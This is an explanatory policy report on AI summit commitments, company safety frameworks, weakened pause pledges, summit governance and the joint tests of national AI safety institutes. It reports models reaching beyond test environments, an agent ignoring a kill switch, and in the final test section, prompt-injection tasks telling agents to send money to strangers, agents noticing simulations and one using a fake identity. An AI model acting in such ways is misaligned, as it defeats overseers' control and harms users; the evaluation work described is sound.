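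A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its Seoul promise. A framework could meet every paragraph of the Seoul text and still score badly against the standards of nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also looked at research and other evidence outside the frameworks. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

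### What outsiders can see

The signatories also affirmed eight "current best practices", which got less attention. These practices include testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, securing unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They are nearly the same as the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had also made those commitments, so a study of the White House list gives some idea of how well companies have followed the Seoul practices.

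Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met each one. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

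The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero, and none got more than two of the three available points, so the average can't exceed 21%.) A zero could mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected, which would be alarming, or that it prefers not to describe its security publicly. Wang and colleagues had no way to tell which, so they gave a zero in both cases.

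Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and similar ways of identifying AI-generated content, in many cases because they made no audio or image models and so had no such content to identify. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

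A company's safety framework may not describe what the company does. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version, published in August. Outsiders could work this out only because xAI had published the draft.

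Most cases leave no such trail. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that most of the measures in its framework were fully in operation, but the institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify such claims. Public documents are good evidence of what a company promised, when, and how the wording changed. Someone would need access to the company's records to find out what happened inside it when a model came close to a threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend, as a modest first step, that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about each part of it.

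### Companies rewrite their pause promises

Important wording in the frameworks has changed since the Paris deadline. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Its reviewers singled out version 3 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, which changed a commitment to pause into something the company would consider depending on its competitors. They also noted that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what rivals do. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, which may affect its tone, but Stelling and colleagues, whose scores predate Anthropic's change, had already found commitments that weakened between versions without a clear justification.

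Google said in the framework it published around the time of the Paris summit that some safeguards do little for society unless every frontier company adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on what others did. The companies argue that if one laboratory stops and four continue, the four will still develop the dangerous capability, and the most cautious company will have lost its influence over how they do it.

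The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind, because a pause would then delay a new capability only briefly. It is weaker for a company in the lead, whose restraint does keep the capability off the market for a while. The argument also makes the promise very hard to trigger, because if each company waits for the others, none has to stop. One of the institute's reviewers warned that the arrangement rewards a race to the bottom.

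The case that the four companies broke their word is clearer where they did not explain their changes. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text has no exception for competitors, but the clause that lets approaches evolve applies to all eight paragraphs, so a company that announced a change and gave its reasons can say it followed the text. Stelling and colleagues note that, without a log of changes, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Frequent revision makes this harder. METR lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and the company had published its fifth version of 2026 by November.

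There is also evidence that companies hold models back. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute describes it as one of the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. This is roughly the sequence paragraph IV sets out, and Anthropic gave up revenue in the meantime. Within days of the release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security.

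In September 2026 OpenAI paused testing after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI was reacting to an incident, whereas a framework is meant to set the stopping point in advance. Both cases show that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure, but neither shows that the Seoul promises were the reason, since the companies may have acted out of fear of lawsuits, regulators or the models themselves.

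### From voluntary framework to legal duty

Legislators have since adopted the idea. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

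New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both it and California's law require developers to report critical safety incidents, a subject the Seoul text barely covered. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but both laws shorten it to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body.

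Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In Europe, the AI Act places special obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice sets out one way to meet them, and its safety chapter was drafted over several rounds with comments from providers and civil society, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signatories supply a framework to the EU's AI Office and must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Nothing in the Seoul text is that exact. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.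 Mistral never published this kind of document for Seoul, but it may have to give one to the AI Office if one of its models is advanced enough to be covered.

These laws fix the two most important weaknesses in the Seoul text, because an authority can now ask for the document and punish a company for ignoring it. They do less to control what the document says. Under SB 53, a company still writes the rules it can be fined for breaking, so its lawyers have a reason to keep them vague. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If other companies also put more detail in their voluntary policies than in their compliance frameworks, their most detailed promises may be the hardest to enforce.

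Several places now legally require what companies promised in Seoul, a public framework with thresholds. This is the best case so far for the view that declarations make legislation easier, although legislators could have directly copied Anthropic's framework, which existed before the summit. Seoul more likely contributed by spreading the practice. Twelve companies had a framework by the time California's law took effect, so the industry would have had difficulty arguing that writing one was impractical.

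### The pledges of September and December 2026

Companies have kept making voluntary promises alongside the new laws. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links it to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. Five of the six companies had signed up in Seoul, and Nvidia had joined later. All six had already published frameworks, so the new pledge included none of the eight companies that fell short of their Seoul promises.

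Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems. Each also promised that an internal team would check that these controls work, an independent external auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would receive the reports. These are the governance practices that Stelling and colleagues found missing. But the four points contain no risk thresholds and no promise to stop, and they don't require the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

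Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that companies may still face a penalty, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against one that breaks a public promise. That route is uncertain, since Trump left out the commission when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

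The accord had no deadlines until the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

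The next day, 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, had arranged confidential discussions with AI companies after a meeting in Scotland in September. The ten principles are much broader than the accord. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern", and another is that decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty must remain with humans. They also call for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems.

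| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 6 | Several that helped draft the text |
| What each has to produce | A public safety framework | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nothing specific |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
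| Duty to stop | If the company can't keep risk below its threshold | None | None |
| Who checks | Nobody named | An auditor the company chooses, and its board | Nobody named |
| Penalty | None | None announced | None |

The foundation's launch text, in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and that the principles are meant to help people ask the right questions. The document may do that as a statement of values, but as a commitment it would fail the Toronto group's first test because it gives companies no distinct, measurable action. It is also unclear whether any company signed it. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, refers to Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none has formally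 signed them.

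## The risk thresholds ministers promised for Paris

On 22 May 2024, the day after sixteen companies signed their commitments in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on risk thresholds of their own. Both groups' deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. Eleven companies had published a safety framework by about that date, but the governments had no shared thresholds when the summit began.

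### What the ministers agreed

Under the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers would identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" and define the capabilities that could create such risks.

"Absent appropriate mitigations" means assessors would judge a model without its safeguards, such as its training to refuse questions about weapons. A developer could still release a model above the threshold if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Crossing a threshold would therefore have required a developer to do more to reduce the risk, but not necessarily to stop.

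Ministers had already done some of the groundwork by naming two kinds of dangerous capability. One is the ability to give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also listed what an assessor might consider, including how well a model's safeguards resist attack, how people might misuse it and how many people it reaches.

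The ministers had not decided how to measure any of this. "Meaningfully assist" becomes a threshold only when someone chooses a test and a cut-off, and agreeing on the cut-off was the hard part of the promise. For biological weapons, a test might compare novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine, and the cut-off would be the gap between them that governments refuse to accept.

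No ministry or institute was responsible for writing a first draft. The statement mentions companies, civil society and academia as partners but gives none of them a task, and it does not specify who would consider the resulting proposals.

### What reached Paris

The publicly visible work on thresholds came mainly from researchers and the OECD, which opened a public consultation in the summer of 2024. After the Paris summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, dated August 2025. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but the 27 countries did not present a joint proposal for adoption at the Paris summit.

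In the Paris statement, governments noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but adopted no thresholds and set no new date for them. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries best placed to object, did not sign, but neither refused because the thresholds were missing. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, which was at least compatible with wanting more work on severe risks. The American position made shared thresholds unlikely whatever the text said, because most leading developers are American.

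By then the promise had faded from accounts of the series. A few weeks before Paris, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford group, listed the summits' achievements, including the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments, the scientific report and the new safety institutes, but not the governments' work on thresholds. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues were unlikely to have overlooked a success, because one of them, Henry de Zoete, had been Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul, and organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop for the memo.

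### Whether thresholds came too early

One defence of the ministers is that nobody could have set good thresholds in nine months. They had conceded in the same paragraph of the Seoul statement that governments needed "more empirical data with regard to certain risks". A poor threshold could also do harm. If it were too high, developers could cite it as official permission, and if it were too low, models that posed no real danger would exceed it and companies would learn to ignore it.

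*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a June 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains the difficulty. It distinguishes two kinds of threshold that the Seoul text treats as one. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing more than a given sum by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold limits what the model can do, such as carrying out a certain type of attack without help. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern what people care about, but no one can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. The researchers therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds as a foundation but rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They thought regulators should explore risk thresholds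 too, because regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set them.

This is a reason to delay the first of the ministers' two tasks, identifying unacceptable levels of risk. It is a weaker reason to delay the second, defining dangerous capabilities, because nine of the twelve company frameworks include capability thresholds and Anthropic had published its own before Seoul. Governments could have compared the companies' thresholds and said which they thought too loose. The EU, which endorsed the Seoul statement, already had a threshold in its AI Act. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can change the number. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but the example shows that governments can set a threshold before the science is settled and revise it later.

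Ministers could also have reported in Paris that the science was not ready, listed the missing evidence and set a new date. That would have kept the promise open with little difficulty. Because they said nothing, outsiders could not tell whether governments had tried and failed, postponed the work or forgotten it.

### How the promise could lapse

France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, were all among the 27 countries that made the promise. Since every host after Seoul had agreed to it, the failure to deliver it must come from how the summit series works and what governments wanted.

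Nobody had the job of reminding the ministers. Velasco and colleagues describe a "light" arrangement, in which the host runs almost everything, as cheap and quick to adapt but prone to patchy records and loss of knowledge between meetings. A permanent official keeping a list of outstanding promises would have asked the 27 ministries in autumn 2024 who was drafting the proposals. Without one, any minister who raised the subject would also have been admitting to having done little about it.

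People and governments also changed. Britain held an election in July 2024, six weeks after Seoul, and de Zoete left his post as the prime minister's AI adviser that month. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, three weeks before Paris. Work on the thresholds could have survived one change of government if officials elsewhere had kept it going. But Britain, the co-chair that had done most to start the summits, and the United States, which had the most advanced companies, both changed governments before the deadline.

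The host's freedom to set the agenda also contributed to the failure. The memo treats this freedom as a strength too, since a head of government who can shape a summit is more likely to invest effort in it. It credits the rapid sequence of meetings with keeping participants accountable, and gives as an example the companies' promise to present frameworks in Paris. The ministers' promise was on the same schedule, but each company had to produce its own document, which reporters could ask for by name. The 28 governments were jointly responsible for one proposal, so there was no obvious person to ask.

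### Why hosts widened the agenda

The summits' agenda had started to widen before Paris. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the Bletchley meeting to draw attention to the rapid development of AI and its security risks, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a briefing paper for the Swiss government by its environment and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA). In Seoul, ministers adopted three priorities, and their statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, which covers shared benefits, skills and poorer countries' access.

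France widened the programme much further. Before the summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* reported about 90 invited countries, two "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and dozens of side events. Safety work became part of one track called "Trust". GovAI thought that a wider programme might bring in emerging economies and raise interest in the summit series, but was uncertain about its other effects. The Swiss ministries later judged that Paris, unlike the two earlier summits, had not focused on risks and safety.

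There were good reasons for some of this. Velasco and colleagues warn that a meeting devoted only to the dangers of advanced AI can seem to neglect its benefits, and that a select group invites the criticism that "a small club of rich countries" is deciding for everyone. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Their pressing questions are about computing power, local languages, jobs and energy, so an agenda limited to thresholds gives them little reason to send a minister. Severe risks would still affect them, though, because a biological attack planned with a model's help would not be confined to the country that developed the model.

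India presented the New Delhi summit as a correction to earlier ones. It was the first in the series held in the Global Majority, the term *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Tech Policy Press) uses for the countries outside the rich West where most people live. India put those countries' needs first in the programme. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), from the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, describes a shift from narrow safety to inclusion, equity and development. Supporters of this wider agenda also asked who would carry it out. Research ICT Africa asked what the declaration would mean for governance led by the Global South, and Tech Policy Press pointed to the barriers that still keep people from these countries out of the decisions.

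Companies also made promises at the New Delhi summit, under a name similar to that of the Seoul commitments. The "New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments" are two voluntary schemes, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. In one, companies work together on evidence about how people use AI, so that governments can judge its impact on jobs, skills and productivity. The other concerns AI in many languages. Both could be useful, and data on real-world use might even help measure misuse. Neither commits companies to assess severe risks or hold back a model. These schemes and the declaration's own voluntary initiatives left the Seoul ministers' question about risk thresholds unresolved.

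The summits' broader agenda doesn't by itself explain why the thresholds disappeared, since France could have set aside time for them in its Trust track. The broader agenda did make the omission easier to miss, because Paris and New Delhi each had enough new material to announce without them.

### The Oxford proposals

The January 2025 memo is the most detailed plan for keeping the series on course. Its writers come from Oxford, research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and not all of them agreed with every recommendation. They wanted to add some structure without losing national leaders' interest, so they rejected both the current improvised approach and a full international organisation.

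Their secretariat would be a small team that stays on from one summit to the next and works alongside staff each host appoints. It could track earlier commitments and would grow only if the summit series did. They considered giving the job to an existing organisation but thought some countries might not trust it. China, for example, is not a member of the OECD, so it might not accept a secretariat there.

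They also proposed an annual summit prepared jointly by a troika of the previous, present and next hosts, under a multi-year plan. Between summits, technical experts and ministers from a core group would hold a meeting to review the science, check progress on earlier promises and prepare for the next summit. The Toronto studies of the G20 also found higher compliance where ministers had met, although they could not show that the meetings caused it.

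The last major proposal was to split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover governance of the most advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI industries or relevant rules, and the leading companies would attend, possibly as observers. The member countries would set the agenda jointly, whoever was hosting. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover AI in the public interest, with the host choosing the subjects.

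*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), an update by a partly different group of writers, found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and again argued for most of the original proposals.

| Proposal of January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hosts chosen two years in advance | Partly adopted: hosts are known up to 2028 |
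| Small secretariat kept on between summits | Not adopted |
| Troika of previous, present and next hosts | Partly adopted: the next host co-chairs Geneva, and earlier hosts will receive invitations |
| Agenda for several years, set by a core group | Not adopted |
| Interim ministerial meetings that track promises | Not adopted |
| Separate track for advanced AI | Not adopted |
| Regular links with the UN | Partly adopted: Geneva will adjoin a UN agency's AI summit |

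The clearest step is the handover between Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will co-chair the 2027 summit before hosting in 2028 (Middle East AI News, *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). The precedent is discouraging, though. Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit, and the thresholds still were not taken up in Paris. A co-chair can pass on contacts and plans, but it has no duty to raise promises that the new host would prefer to leave alone.

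The lack of interim meetings matters more as the summits move further apart. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, and Paris about nine months after Seoul. New Delhi followed a year later, and Geneva will follow after another 16 months. The memo identified risks in a six-month cycle, which leaves little time to carry anything out. But annual summits were meant to come with a check midway between them, and the gaps have lengthened without one.

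Under the memo, only Track 1 countries could choose the hosts or become one. Its provisional list of fifteen countries and the EU does not include Switzerland, so the plan, applied strictly, would have barred the government now organising the summit from hosting it. The list does include China, which did not join the Seoul statement. Including China could let the core group set thresholds that cover more of the world's developers, but it would also make agreement harder.

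How much the reforms would have helped the Seoul promise depends on why it stalled. A secretariat and an interim meeting would probably have exposed the missing draft in time for someone to write one, but they could not have made the Trump administration want it. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 memo that the main challenge is to secure lasting political will, and that any institution requires governments to give up some autonomy.

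### A tracker from outside the summits

A week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 partners in business, research and civil society, promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on "past and future commitments" from the summits. It wanted to state what governments and companies had agreed at each one and "exactly where we stand on implementation". That would be the first public record of this kind for the whole series.

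The first result came in July, when Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub during the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Organisations will use the hub to document what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and what effect it has had. An annual report will assess the entries using a method developed with outside groups. The hub "will begin to track" actions that come out of summits. Ten months after the promise, the public still cannot look up the status of a summit commitment, and will not get access to the hub until spring 2027, a few months before the Geneva summit.

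The hub's design may also miss lapsed promises, the cases that most need attention. Organisations have a reason to record projects they are proud of, and partners help to fund the hub. But no single ministry was responsible for the Seoul thresholds, so nobody has a reason to submit an entry on them. To catch lapsed promises, the staff would have to extract each commitment from the summit texts and ask the signatories what became of it, much as the Toronto group does for the G7. The February announcement described something close to that, but it is unclear from the July one whether this is still the plan.

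### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The Geneva summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government had earlier said that hosting would let it influence the debate on AI governance, strengthen Switzerland as a centre of research and innovation, and highlight international law and fundamental rights. In September 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, put attracting AI companies to Switzerland first among his aims and progress in international cooperation second, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. He favours regulation but wants to keep it minimal so that it doesn't hold back innovation.

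Some of the practical choices favour follow-up. Rösti would rather have the ministers responsible for AI than heads of state, because he thinks their discussions would be more concrete. Those ministers could also carry out decisions when they got home. In July he told an audience that Switzerland wanted "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Neither he nor the official plans have named a permanent staff. The summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's ITU. Preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" will collect ideas from governments, companies and civil society, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Reviewing earlier promises is not among the announced purposes of those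 events.

Members of the Swiss parliament have revived something very close to the Seoul promise. In October 2026, politicians from every group in the National Council, the larger chamber, demanded that the summit centre on global AI risks, according to Schurter (2026) in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The standards would depend on the models' capabilities and effects, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The sponsors said that being a good host was not enough, and asked for more resources and an explicit goal so that the summit would work towards results that others can check.

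The government's response has been mixed. In November it rejected a separate motion on international rules for severe AI risks, though it shared some of the concerns behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It was willing to accept the cross-party motions but gave no reasons. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council and one of their sponsors, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* column that the government had hesitated at first and then become keen on the idea. Andrey wants Geneva to do for the most critical AI systems what Basel has done for large banks, whose regulators have negotiated common rules there for over fifty years.

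The National Council votes on the motions next. If parliament adopts them, the Swiss government will have a duty to parliament to pursue standards. None of the 27 ministers in Seoul had such a duty to their own legislatures. Switzerland would still need other governments, including the United States, to agree, and only seven months remain before the summit.

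## The network of national AI safety institutes

On 21 May 2024, the day before ministers in Seoul promised to work on thresholds, the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to connect their AI safety institutes. Their Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science was no more legally binding than the ministers' text. But several of the institutes already existed and had staff to test AI models. The network opened six months later. By July 2026 it had run three joint tests and finished its first guidance document.

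### How an institute tests a model

In most countries, no law entitles a safety institute to access a model before release, so it has to reach an agreement with the developer. The US institute signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests leading models before release. A British minister told the House of Lords that it has early access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. By contrast, the EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act. It can demand information from developers and run its own evaluations, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

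Staff then give the model questions and tasks in areas such as hacking or biology. They often test it as an agent, a model that can use tools and take many steps without human help. A poor result may only mean that the test was poor, so they vary the instructions, tools and computing power to find out how well the model can do, a process called capability elicitation. They also read transcripts of the attempts, because broken test software sometimes causes a failure.

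Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. The UK institute reportedly found several serious weaknesses in one model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. The institute may also publish its findings, usually without details that would help an attacker.

Britain's institute can't stop a release, however. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in parliament in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The institute concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks and may never have tested for such images, but even if it had, it could only have warned xAI.

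### What a network can add

Institutes that test the same model separately may get different results, because small differences in method can change the results a lot. Agreeing on methods makes their results comparable. The institutes can also divide up work that none of them could easily do alone, such as checking whether a model's safeguards hold up in Kiswahili and Telugu as well as in English.

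A more ambitious step would be recognition, in which one government accepts another's test results. A developer could then go through one set of tests instead of ten, and a country without the staff to test a model could rely on another country's results. Shared methods have to come first, since no government would want to rely on results it can't interpret. The network has worked on methods and joint tests, but none of the principles its members have agreed on commits them to accepting each other's results.

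### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the United States became the first chair, and the members chose to start with three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large, general-purpose models), and risk assessment for advanced systems. They also announced more than $11 million in funding, according to the *FACT SHEET* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations and affirmed the Seoul text as their starting point.

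The network's members differed slightly from the governments that had made the promise. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China was in neither group, although it had attended the Bletchley summit. The members are still the same nine countries and the EU.

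The network kept its costs down by meeting where its experts were already going. In December 2025 it met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There it dropped "AI Safety" from its name, made Britain the coordinator, and worked out what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement, all of which a company or government could accept without changing much. For instance, evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and give the uncertainty in their results.

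The five open questions were harder. They included what evaluators should keep secret, how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it, and whether tests should be based on a "risk model", a theory of how the capability being tested could lead to real harm.

The network's latest meeting, held in Seoul in July 2026 alongside another research conference, coincided with the completion of its first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and companies. It covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), make two evaluations comparable and elicit a model's abilities, and what records to keep. In February the UK institute had said that, as coordinator, it would lead work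 on more detailed guidance later in the year, so the network kept that promise with five months of the year left.

Members also published papers on three of the five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what to disclose, and France's about priorities when time and money are short. These are the views of individual institutes, not agreed positions. Members published no paper on the other two questions, which concerned risk models and how flexible report templates should be. The gap on risk models matters for the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, because it is difficult to set a limit on a capability without an agreed account of how it leads to harm.

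### The three joint tests

The network ran its first joint test in November 2024 and its second in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The network's third joint testing exercise was the largest, and members published its first results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. It tested AI agents in two strands, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

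| | Leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested as agents | One larger model with closed weights (A), one smaller model with open weights (B) | Two open models (E and F) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | Two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode |
| Who took part | Nine members; Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated and graded | The UK, the EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them |
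| Main result | Average pass rates of about 46% (A) and 23% (B) | Settings affected the two models differently; faulty test machines may have hidden some ability |

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method for the strand on leaks and fraud. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history, and an agent passed by refusing. In others, the request was harmless but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the hidden instruction failed. A third group was made up of ordinary requests with a trap, such as emailing someone who shares a name with another contact. The safe response was to ask which one the user meant. The tools were simulated, so the agents sent no real money or messages.

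Pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. In the previous exercise, which tested conversations instead of agents, the best results reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues think this may mean that agents have greater safety problems, though the two exercises used different models and topics.

The pass rates probably make the agents look more dangerous than they were. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. Cases that graders could not assess, often because of a technical fault, still counted in the total, which lowered the rate further. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low score can therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, and an incompetent agent may become more dangerous as it improves.

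The sample was also small. A difference of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks, and each model attempted each set only once. Agents sometimes realised they were in a simulation. In English this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent submitted an application under a fake identity while reminding the user to act only within the law.

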